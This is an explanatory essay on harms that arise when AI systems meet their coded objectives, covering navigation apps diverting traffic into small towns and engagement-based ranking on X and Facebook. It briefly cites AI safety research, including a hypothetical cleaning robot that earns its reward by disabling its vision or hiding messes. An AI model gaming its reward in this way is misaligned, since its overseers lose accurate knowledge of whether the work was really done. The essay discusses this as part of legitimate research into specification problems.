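# Harmful side effects of AI systems that meet their specifications

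## Malfunction, misuse, side effect and design choice

A harmful side effect of an AI system is a harm that nobody intended and that occurs while the system does what its developers built it to do. The software has no bug, and no outsider has tampered with it. A social media feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement (recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time) can spread hostile posts because they draw replies. A hospital score that predicts next year's medical costs can give low scores to sick patients whose care has cost little so far. These cases count as AI incidents, events where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. They are awkward to investigate because engineers usually look for something that broke, and these systems worked as designed.

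An event that looks like a side effect may instead be explained as a malfunction, misuse or a design choice. A malfunction is behaviour that departs from the objective in the code because of a bug, fault or error. Misuse is using a system to do harm, against the developer's intention. A design choice is a decision about what a system optimizes or where people use it. People still disagree about whether a harm that the developer knew of and accepted is part of that choice or a side effect of it. The distinction matters in practice because engineers can repair a malfunction and guard against misuse, but a side effect will probably continue until somebody changes the objective or the setting.

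### Purpose, objective and behaviour

Classifying a case requires three descriptions of the system. The stated purpose is what the developer or deployer says the system is for. The coded objective is the quantity the system predicts or maximizes. The observed behaviour is what happens once people use it. A navigation app's stated purpose might be to help drivers avoid slowdowns, and its coded objective might be the lowest estimated travel time. Its observed behaviour would be the routes drivers receive and the streets where their cars end up. The stated purpose and coded objective together make up the specification. A system can meet one and miss the other, so the claim that it met its specification is incomplete until someone states which part it met.

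Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, writing for DeepMind's safety team in *Building safe artificial intelligence* (2018), drew a similar distinction. The ideal specification is what the designers want, the design specification is what they write down (such as a reward function), and the revealed specification is the objective an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. These terms closely match those above, but an ideal specification is in the designers' minds, whereas a stated purpose is on record and others can hold the company to it.

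Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a program should achieve, had its own version of the split. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) takes it from the software theorist Michael Jackson. Requirements describe the situation that people want in the world. A specification, in Jackson's narrower sense, gives engineers enough information to build the machine, and the program implements the specification. The requirements can be wrong, the specification can fail to deliver them, or the program can have faults. Jackson's theory also explains why a correct machine can do damage that it has no information about. The machine and the world share only the facts that the machine can sense or affect. A navigation app, for example, receives the speed of the phones on a street but not the noise outside a bedroom window.

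*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of small simulated worlds in which a learning program receives a reward while a second function, hidden from the program, measures compliance with the intended safe behaviour. Poor performance is a robustness problem if the two functions agree and a specification problem if they differ. Outside the laboratory, nobody has the second function, and outside observers sometimes lack the first too. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns' streets*, nobody outside the companies knows exactly how the apps calculate routes. A volunteer map editor told the organisation that Waze, the Google-owned navigation app, uses a standard path-search method called A* and does not take legal speed limits as an input, but he said he did not know much more.

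### Two ways to meet the objective and do harm

Sometimes the coded objective is a poor proxy for the purpose. A proxy is a measurable quantity that developers use in place of one that is hard to measure, such as medical cost in place of sickness. Proxies are unavoidable and often harmless, but according to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The proxy and the purpose were correlated under the old conditions, but a system that strongly optimizes the proxy will tend to reach conditions where improving it no longer serves the purpose.

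*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls the extreme form reward hacking. Its example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot whose designers reward it for an environment free of messes. The robot could collect that reward by disabling its vision so that it finds no messes, or by covering the messes with something it cannot see through.

In other cases the system serves its purpose but harms something that the objective leaves out. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot whose task is to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in the path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designers could add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot might also damage electrical sockets, walls and other things, and listing them all may not be feasible. A general penalty on "change to the environment" also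 causes problems, because a robot that minimized the difference between the room's present and initial states would resist changes that other people made. The researchers write that the designer should have formalized something closer to doing the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", but nobody has formalized common sense.

Economists call costs of this sort negative externalities. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook on traffic modelling, defines an externality as a cost or benefit that one person's decision brings to another person who had no say in it. Amodei and colleagues treat avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, and they see no problem with a side effect that everyone likes.

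Kulynych and colleagues fit both kinds of harm into one piece of mathematics. Suppose that a company can adjust its system's settings, θ, and suppose (generously) that it cares about social benefit as well as its own gain. Let B(θ) be the true benefit to everyone whom the system affects, and B̂(θ) the version of that benefit in the company's own specification. The company looks at the settings where it cannot raise its own gain or B̂ without lowering the other, and from these it picks the one with the highest B̂. Call that setting θ*. Had it known the true B, the same procedure would have led to some other setting, θ°. The externality is the difference:

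ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°)

A negative ΔB is a harm, and ΔB is zero if B̂ equals B. B̂ can be wrong because the company misjudges what its users need, which is the poor proxy problem again, or because it contains no term for people who never use the product, as in the vase example. For one class of smooth, strictly concave functions, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error when the error is small. This analysis depends heavily on the assumption that the company means well. Kulynych and colleagues point out that a provider may have no incentive to care about B, or may profit from leaving others to bear the harms, and they expect more harm from such a provider than from one that merely lacks information.

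### One street, four explanations

Suppose that a navigation app sends heavy traffic, lorries included, down a residential street. The residents see the same lorries whatever the cause.

In a map error, the app's map is wrong about the roads, so the route through the street is not really the fastest. This is a malfunction because the app's behaviour departs from its coded objective, and correcting the map fixes the behaviour without changing the objective. Something like this seems to have happened in Rungis, a town of about 5,600 people near Paris with an enormous wholesale food market. AlgorithmWatch reports that the mayor called a volunteer Waze editor about a crossroads that jammed every morning. Together they found that the map put streets in the wrong category and did not account for a new bypass. These errors may not explain the whole jam, since six months into the cooperation some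 residents and shopkeepers saw an improvement and others saw none.

**Faked congestion.** Now the map is right, but someone has fed the app false reports of a jam on the main road to push traffic elsewhere. The routes are wrong for much the same reason as before, bad data, but this is misuse because someone supplied the data on purpose. According to the technology news site Android Authority, the artist Simon Weckert made Google Maps show a traffic jam on an empty street by pulling a wagon of 99 smartphones along it, each with its own SIM card and running Maps. The wagon had to keep moving, and a single car passing at normal speed was enough to clear the jam from the map. Weckert was making art and did no obvious harm. New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) reported that some Los Angeles residents invented crashes near their homes to divert drivers from their streets, a tactic that Waze had begun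 to fight. These residents are a borderline case of misuse, since they wanted relief for themselves and the harm to the next street over was incidental.

A navigation app coded to minimize travel time can send lorries through a town as a side effect. The map is accurate, the traffic reports are honest, nobody has interfered, and the app meets its objective by finding a street that really is quicker. Tremuson, a Breton town of fewer than 2,200 people beside a busy expressway, fits this description. Its mayor told AlgorithmWatch that the apps suggest the town centre as soon as delays appear on the expressway, which brings heavy goods vehicles onto a road that cannot cope with them. He also said that he had seen the suggestion when the main road was hardly congested, which would suggest an error instead. In *Effets collatéraux du développement de Waze sur le réseau secondaire*, a written question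 to the government, the French deputy Janvier said that Waze had cut travel times but had also clogged secondary roads.

Kulynych and colleagues calculated how slow highway traffic must get before Waze sends drivers through Leonia, New Jersey, a town just outside one of the bridges into New York City. They did not know Waze's algorithm, so they assumed that it routes drivers through the town whenever that is faster. They estimated that driving through Leonia normally takes about four minutes. The same stretch of highway takes longer than that once its average speed falls below roughly 31 miles per hour, and Waze would then divert cars into the town. If Leonia could slow traffic on each street segment by up to 75 per cent, highway speed would have to fall to 19 miles per hour before this happened, but residents' own trips would also be slower. Leonia instead closed its streets to non-local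 traffic, and the closure proved illegal.

**The makers knew and left it unchanged.** In this case the app, its code, its objective and the lorries are the same, but the makers understood the effect and left the routing alone. The label changes because of who knew, and when. People disagree about whether the effect is now a design choice. Some hold that an accepted harm is part of the decision. Others reply that the makers still did not want it, and that almost every product has some drawback that its makers know about.

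The public evidence of what Waze knew is limited. In December 2014 the Associated Press' *People finding their 'waze' to once-hidden streets* (2014) quoted Waze's Julie Mossler, who had answered a Los Angeles resident's complaint by writing that drivers would look for alternatives to the main roads "with or without Waze". A few weeks later she told the Los Angeles Times' *New traffic apps may be pushing cars into residential areas* (2015) that Waze had seen no data to suggest unusually heavy use of any one residential street. A spokesman for the city's transportation department, with which Waze shared data, told New Hampshire Public Radio that he could not name any one reason for the extra traffic. A complaint shows that a company was told of a problem, but not that the company had measured the problem or traced it to its own product.

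In France, a decree of August 2022 requires navigation services to try to avoid routes that put massive traffic on secondary roads, and it lets local authorities mark those roads. In May 2023 the deputy Potier, in *Circulation routière sur les territoires et assistants de navigation*, complained that the apps still chose the shortest or fastest path. By then a company could hardly claim not to know about the general effect. It could perhaps claim that it lacked data, because the minister said in his answer that October that the portal through which towns would edit the national road database was still unfinished.

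### Harm that emerges in use

The harm in Tremuson is emergent, meaning that it appears only when the system meets users, markets or institutions. A test with a single car would have missed it, because one driver on a side street bothers nobody. A 2018 study from Berkeley's Institute of Transportation Studies, cited by AlgorithmWatch, found that during congestion only 20 per cent of drivers need to follow an app's suggestions to create new jams, both further up the main road and on the alternative routes. The drivers themselves may also lose time. The standard model in *Transportation Network Analysis* assumes that a driver will switch routes to save a minute even if the switch delays everyone else by an hour in total. When all drivers behave this way, every one of them can have a slower trip than under some other division of the traffic. A quantity that is a good proxy for one driver's purpose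 therefore becomes a poor one when many drivers act on it.

French towns have also reacted, cutting speed limits from 50 to 30 kilometres per hour on some stretches, partly in the hope that data showing slower speeds will make navigation apps drop the route. The sociologist Antoine Courmont told AlgorithmWatch that some towns worry about pushing the traffic onto their neighbours.

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why deliberate action so often has results that nobody planned. Two of his answers were ignorance and error. Another was the "imperious immediacy of interest", where people want the intended result so much that they do not consider what else will follow. This makes it harder to separate side effects from design choices, because these people could have known about the other effects but did not look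 for them.

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum applied a similar idea to software in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises their scheme, preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises in the context of use. A program can therefore be unbiased at release and become biased later, when different people start to use it or society changes. "Emergent" describes where a harm arises, not whether anyone could have predicted it.

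Amodei and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning and classed side effects as accidents. They define an accident as a case where a designer had a certain task in mind but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". They sort accidents by where the process went wrong, and they trace both side effects and reward hacking to a wrong objective, one that would lead to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". The outline of *Safe Machine Learning*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, also lists the two together as specification problems. In the terms used above, both are side effects because the system meets its coded objective, whereas harm from poor training data under a correct objective is closer to a malfunction.

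The grouping suits engineers, who want to know which part of their work to redo, but it fits less well once a product has been on the market for some years. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the categories to real deployments and looked for aspects of each case that existing frameworks do not adequately address. One difficulty is the word "unexpected" in the definition of an accident. If an app sends lorries down a street in its first year and this surprises its designers, it counts as an accident. Once the designers have read the complaints and confirmed the cause, it no longer fits the definition, although neither the code nor the street has changed.

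## X's feed: ranking by predicted engagement and the spread of hostile posts

The social network X, called Twitter until 2023, opens by default on the "For You" feed, where software selects and orders the posts. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of such feeds as promoting posts that users value, which should keep them on the platform. The coded objective, however, is a weighted sum of predictions about how each user will engage with a post, and users often engage with posts they hate.

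### How a post gets its score

The most detailed public account of the current code is *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post whose author read X's August 2026 release with the help of AI. When someone opens the feed, X's servers gather a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts that the person follows and some from strangers. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely this particular person is to like each post, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on, for about sixty actions. The ranking code multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

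score(u, p) = w₁P₁(u, p) + w₂P₂(u, p) + … + wₙPₙ(u, p)

Here u is the user, p is the post, Pᵢ is the predicted probability that the user takes action i, and wᵢ is the weight on that action. In a few terms, Pᵢ is a predicted quantity instead, such as seconds of viewing. Unwelcome actions, such as reporting the post, have negative weights. Posts with high scores appear near the top of the feed.

Most large platforms rank posts in a similar way. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop with people from seven platforms, describes the core of a ranking algorithm as typically a linear combination of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms. The model learns to make these predictions from past behaviour, but people have to choose how much weight each one gets. Platforms want the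 weights that keep the most users in the long run, but Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to find them.

The weights in X's ranking algorithm became public in stages. Twitter released its ranking code on 31 March 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* found that it was a standard engagement-prediction algorithm and that the release left out the trained models and the data. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights from that period: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75, according to Social Media Today. X released new code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), but VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm*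 pointed out that the weights were missing. *What's missing*, a set of unsigned notes on the code, dates their release to 12 August 2026. A like still had a weight of 0.5, a reply now had 5, copying a post's link had 20 and reporting the post had −234.

Suppose the model compares two posts for one user. The first is a holiday photograph from an account she follows, and the second insults the party she votes for. The probabilities in this table are invented, but the weights in the last two rows are real.

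| | Holiday photograph | Insulting post |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of a like | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Predicted probability of a reply | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Score if likes and replies both weigh 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.035 |
| Score with the 2023 weights (0.5 and 13.5) | 0.235 | 0.685 |
| Score with the August 2026 weights (0.5 and 5) | 0.150 | 0.260 |

She is ten times as likely to like the photograph as the insult, so the photograph would rank well above the insult if likes and replies had equal weight. The insult ranks higher because it tempts her to answer back, and the formula gives replies more weight than likes regardless of why she replies.

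The negative weights can lower the insulting post's rank again. If the model also predicts a 1 in 2,000 chance that she will report it, the post's August 2026 score falls by 234 × 0.0005 = 0.117, to 0.143, just below the photograph's. Whether this safeguard works depends on how often angry readers report a post instead of arguing with it.

The weights also make up for rarity, according to a comment in the code, because a rare action with a small weight would hardly affect the score. A large weight therefore does not by itself mean that X values an action highly. The formula multiplies each weight by the chance that this viewer will take the action, not by the number of people who have already taken it. Many people missed this when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

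The code then adjusts the sum. For example, it multiplies the score of a post from a stranger by 0.75 and the score of an author's second post by 0.625. If the insulting post came from a stranger, its score would fall from 0.260 to 0.195, which is still higher than the photograph's. A separate set of rules decides whether a post may appear. Outsiders can read all of this, but they cannot compute the score of a real post because X has not published the trained model. Researchers have to look at people's feeds to find out whether hostile posts rise.

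### Hostile posts in real feeds

Several studies had shown by 2023 that angry posts get a lot of engagement, but this does not show that the ranking is responsible for their spread. People choose whom to follow, and someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking. The same problem arose in research on YouTube. Studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, though many people had suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading them there.

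In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared two feeds for the same person. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users in the United States installed a browser extension that hid the page while it copied the first ten tweets of their engagement-ranked timeline. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. This chronological baseline reflects the person's choice of accounts but not the ranking. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, so they could not pick the most striking comparisons afterwards.

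The researchers measured the differences between the timelines in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much each measure varied in the chronological timeline. Tweets in the engagement timeline were more partisan (0.24 SD) and more hostile to their author's political opponents (also 0.24 SD). Their authors sounded angrier, by 0.47 SD across all tweets and by 0.75 SD across political ones. Readers also felt angrier (0.27 SD) and felt worse about their own political opponents (0.17 SD). Most of these effects are small by the usual conventions of social science, though the 0.75 SD difference is not. The researchers had expected the engagement timeline to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, reasoning that a platform would want them to come back in a good mood, but readers reported more of all four emotions.

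A feed that shows people angry political tweets serves its purpose if they want to see them, so Milli and colleagues asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. On this measure, the engagement timeline scored slightly higher than the chronological one overall (by 0.06 SD), but its political tweets scored lower than the chronological timeline's (by 0.18 SD). Twitter's internal experiments had found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. For political tweets, then, the system met its coded objective but did a poor job of giving people what they said they wanted, as one would expect from a bad proxy.

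These results held up reasonably well. The researchers tested 26 outcomes and corrected for the number of tests, and labels from the language model GPT-4 gave the same broad pattern as the readers' own judgments. However, the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and answering questions about twenty tweets is not much like scrolling. The algorithm also somewhat affects the chronological timeline used as the baseline, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them and may learn to write the sort of post that it promotes. Both would add angry posts to that timeline, so the comparison could understate the ranking's long-run effect.

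A chronological feed can show users more of some kinds of harmful content than a ranked one. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 in which a chronological feed raised the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. On Twitter, users the company had kept on a chronological feed saw about 8 per cent more "marginally abusive" posts per day. In both cases the ranked feed also used measures of quality, which may account for all of the difference, but removing the ranking removes those measures too.

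### Values, replies and X's answer

Epstein and colleagues studied why a feed drifts away from what its users want. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants described their own values using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19, which includes caring, tradition and achievement. A browser extension collected their "For You" feed and the posts available from accounts they followed, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers could then estimate which values made a followed account's post more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

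They compared each person's ranking of the values with two other rankings, using a correlation that runs from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). The correlation was moderately positive for posts from followed accounts (0.302) and slightly negative for the values that the algorithm amplified (−0.150). The correlation with the amplified values was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. In a preregistered replication it was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans, so it looks reliably negative for Democrats and is close to zero for Republicans.

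Replies may be part of the explanation. Participants tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, with correlations of −0.070 for Democrats and 0.056 for Republicans. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded engagement, but X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which a user argues with a post she dislikes, the model learns that she replies to such posts, the feed shows her more of them, and she argues again.

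The loop is plausible, and the worked example above shows how its first turn could happen, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the mismatch itself. The study is observational, as Epstein stressed in remarks that Mint reported, and according to the paper, the mechanism still needs to be tested causally and with more data. The data on individual behaviour cover 961 labelled acts of engagement by 149 people. If the 6.8 per cent applies to those acts, the result for replies rests on about 65 replies. The figure of 27 is 13.5 divided by 0.5, two values from the 2023 documentation, which is older than the feeds. The gap between the parties could also have another cause. Epstein has mentioned that Democrats and Republicans may see different content on X, where the posts with the most engagement mostly express Republican values.

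Press coverage overstated the findings and made them seem more about anger than they were. Engadget's headline, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, refers to ragebait, but the researchers measured values, and even a polite post praising tradition can clash with a reader's values. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from the university institute that partly funded the work, says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the likes and reposts in the paper suggest the opposite. Milli and colleagues remain the better source on hostility, and Epstein and colleagues offer a possible reason for it.

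On 18 August 2026, the day after the paper appeared, Nikita Bier, whom Engadget calls X's former head of product, replied on X that the paper's description was "no longer true". He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait, and that "we were aware that angry replies were causing people to see more". He said that in July X had given the predictor a "15x boost" for posts by friends. Engadget also reports his claim that ragebait had since fallen by an order of magnitude.

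Bier's statement is better evidence for the reply mechanism than the 65 or so replies, because people inside X can see what the ranking does. It also means that the company understood the effect before it changed the weights, though he did not say how long before. The published code only partly matches his account. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that when the user and the poster follow each other, the reply weight for an original post gets a bonus of 15 on top of the ordinary 5. The total of 20 is four times the ordinary weight, not fifteen times.

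The change helps in the worked example. If the user and the holiday photographer follow each other, the photograph now scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.30 and ranks above the insulting post, which stays at 0.26. But the insulting post would still rank above photographs from people who don't follow her back, and a friend's post that makes her furious would also get the bonus. Bier's claim about the result can't be checked against Epstein's feeds, which date from 2024, or against the code, which contains no record of what people saw.

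### Whether the feed changes what people think

A feed can be full of hostile posts without changing anyone's political views. Milli and colleagues found a 0.17 SD drop in users' feelings about the out-group immediately after each tweet, but this effect may have worn off within hours. To find lasting effects, researchers have to change people's feeds for weeks and then ask about their opinions.

For some time, the best experiments of this kind were on Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns both, replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for some users. Over three months, according to Cunningham and colleagues, time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. The mix of political posts also changed substantially. The researchers, who published their results in 2023, detected no effect on political attitudes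 or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and the other one.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching off the algorithm, as these experiments did, might not undo its effects on Facebook and Instagram users who had already spent years with it. On X, they could also test the effect of switching the algorithm on, because some users in 2023 had chosen the chronological feed. They paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, algorithmic or chronological, for an average of seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 who finished, about a quarter had started on the chronological feed.

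Among these 1,206 people, those who switched to the algorithm became somewhat more conservative in their opinions on current politics. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities, such as crime and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. An index of all these political questions moved by 0.12 SD (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21).

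The 3,759 people who had started on the algorithmic feed showed no comparable change. Those who switched to the chronological feed kept their opinions, much as Meta's users had. This group was three times as large as the other, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the missing effect. Gauthier and colleagues found a more likely explanation in the accounts that people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and led users to follow conservative activists. People kept following those activists after the algorithm was turned off, so their chronological feed still included the activists' posts.

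The experiment found no significant effect on affective polarization in either direction, and the estimates were precise. It shows that X's feed can change political opinions, but not that hostile posts caused the change. Opinions moved towards conservative positions, and the politics of the promoted posts could have caused this regardless of their tone. The people who switched the algorithm on were also unusual, since they had opted out of X's default setting before the study began.

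Another experiment on X, published in 2025, tested hostility more directly. Its researchers left people on the algorithmic feed and used a browser extension to move posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or partisan animosity up or down. Gauthier and colleagues report that this did influence affective polarization. Their own result need not conflict with this one, because switching feeds changes the accounts, the topics, the share of unreliable sources and the time that people spend, and some of these effects may cancel out. The extension changed little besides the position of hostile posts.

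If politicians and commentators write angrier posts because the ranking shows such posts to more people, the control group will read them too, and this type of experiment will miss the effect. Cunningham and colleagues add that changes to ranking seldom shift attitudes enough for a typical experiment to detect. The evidence that ranking by engagement amplifies hostile posts is fairly strong, at least for Twitter in 2023. The evidence that those posts then change how people feel about the other party is more recent and depends mainly on the re-ranking experiment.

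### Ranking by what users say they want

If engagement is a poor proxy, a platform could ask people what they want to see and rank posts by their answers. Milli and colleagues tried this with the tweets they had already collected. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then built a new timeline from the ten with the highest scores. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement timeline, and it left readers happier.

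Most of the reduction in hostility, however, came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. The timeline became less partisan mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Ranking by preference may thus produce a calmer feed that agrees more with the reader. How readers felt about either party afterwards did not differ significantly between this timeline and the engagement timeline.

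Some of this could be an artefact of choosing from twenty tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. A user who would welcome a civil post from the other side may not have had one to choose. Milli and colleagues also tried a variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group hostility. It greatly reduced hostile content without adding posts from the reader's own side. The variant supplements users' own wishes with a judgment about what is good for public debate, which somebody at the platform would have to make.

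People can also state general values instead of rating single posts. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used Schwartz's list to re-rank participants' own X feeds in two experiments with 141 and 250 people. In the second, participants set controls for each value and watched the feed change. The resulting order was almost unrelated to X's own, averaging 0.06 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In a blind test, participants could tell their value-ranked feed from the original, but their ability to do so declined as they combined more values, then levelled off. The experiments don't show whether people would be better off after a year with such a feed, and Epstein, who also worked on this project, has said that such feeds could end up echoing personal tastes.

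Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, got more encouraging results by asking people to choose for someone else. Twenty Americans aged 19 to 24 built a news feed for an imaginary person, choosing posts for accuracy and diversity as well as for the person's enjoyment. They rated these feeds as more satisfying than one built for engagement. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately picked people whose behaviour differed from their stated preferences, so the results don't show how common such people are. They do suggest that the wording of the question matters. People may choose more agreeable posts when asked "Do you want to see this?" than when asked "What should this person see?"

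Surveys also produce far less data than clicks, because few users fill them in. Platforms therefore train models to predict what people would have answered, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using such surveys. The predictions are weak, with one platform reporting a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. A ranking based on them alone would be noisy, which is one reason engagement still dominates.

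Companies may also fear losing users' time and advertising money. The evidence for this is mixed. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Twitter in which ranking hostile posts lower did not reduce likes or shares. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), people found recommendations based on what they ideally wanted less tempting than those based on what they actually wanted, and they enjoyed the content less. But they felt they had spent their time better and were more willing to use the service again.

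A company could easily miss a benefit of that kind. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the experiments used to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

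## Facebook's 2018 ranking change: what the company learned and what it did

Bier wrote that people at X knew what angry replies were doing, but he didn't say how long they had known. Many of the dates are on record for Facebook, now called Meta. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, leaked more than 1,300 internal documents, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*. Many of them concern the ranking of posts in the News Feed. Facebook overhauled that ranking in January 2018, and the change was supposed to make time on Facebook better for people. Within ten months a researcher at the company was asking whether it rewarded outrage, and parts of it stayed in place for nearly two years after that.

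### January 2018: the purpose and the points

The head of News Feed announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018). Facebook would predict which posts a person might want to discuss with friends and rank those higher. It would also favour posts from friends and family over those from publishers and businesses, and continue to demote "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said, citing research, that passively consuming videos and articles was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook because of the change.

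Facebook also had a business reason, which it publicised less. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found from the leaked documents that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that staff feared users might eventually leave (*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*). The two motives were fairly compatible, as an employee said in a training video that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

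The coded objective was a points total called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff set the points in a little over a month at the end of 2017. They asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write after getting each kind. The points therefore reflected partly what people valued and partly what would get them to post more.

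| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 according to Metz; Hagey and Horwitz give 30 for an RSVP |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare (at least five different words or so, or in some cases a photo or video) | 30 |

Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The software ranked posts by a weighted sum of predictions, much as X's software does.

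The scale did not follow the surveys very closely. People had answered that whom they interacted with mattered more than how, and many put a low value on reshares of their posts. Yet a significant comment earned 30 times as much as a like, and one from a stranger lost only 70 per cent of its value. That left it worth 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, more than the 5 for an emoji reaction at full value. The points also ignored what the comment said, so a stranger's insult counted as much as a condolence of the same length. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society told CNN that the surveys looked limited, since Facebook's note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

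In late 2017, at least one employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts could inadvertently let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague answered, "It's possible" (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*).

### 2018 and 2019: what staff reported

The change succeeded when measured in its own points. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but people spent more time looking at their News Feeds, according to an internal note from November 2019 cited by Metz. Facebook quickly noticed where the metric hurt usage. In April 2018 it found that relying on MSI was reducing its number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of that September it had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more video.

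Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, and many users felt that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a top Facebook official to complain. A BuzzFeed list about things that white people are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed had trouble reaching anyone with its posts on animals and self-care. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He had a commercial interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13 per cent in the first half of the year. But a team of Facebook data scientists took his complaint seriously enough to write a memo about "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

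In November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when their comments were more negative. The researcher checked 13 other popular publishers and domains and found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. The resulting memo concluded that the financial incentives created by the algorithm did not appear to match the company's mission. The link between negative comments and clicks was a correlation, and negative comments may collect under stories that people would have clicked on anyway. Either way, publishers had a reason to run stories that drew negative comments.

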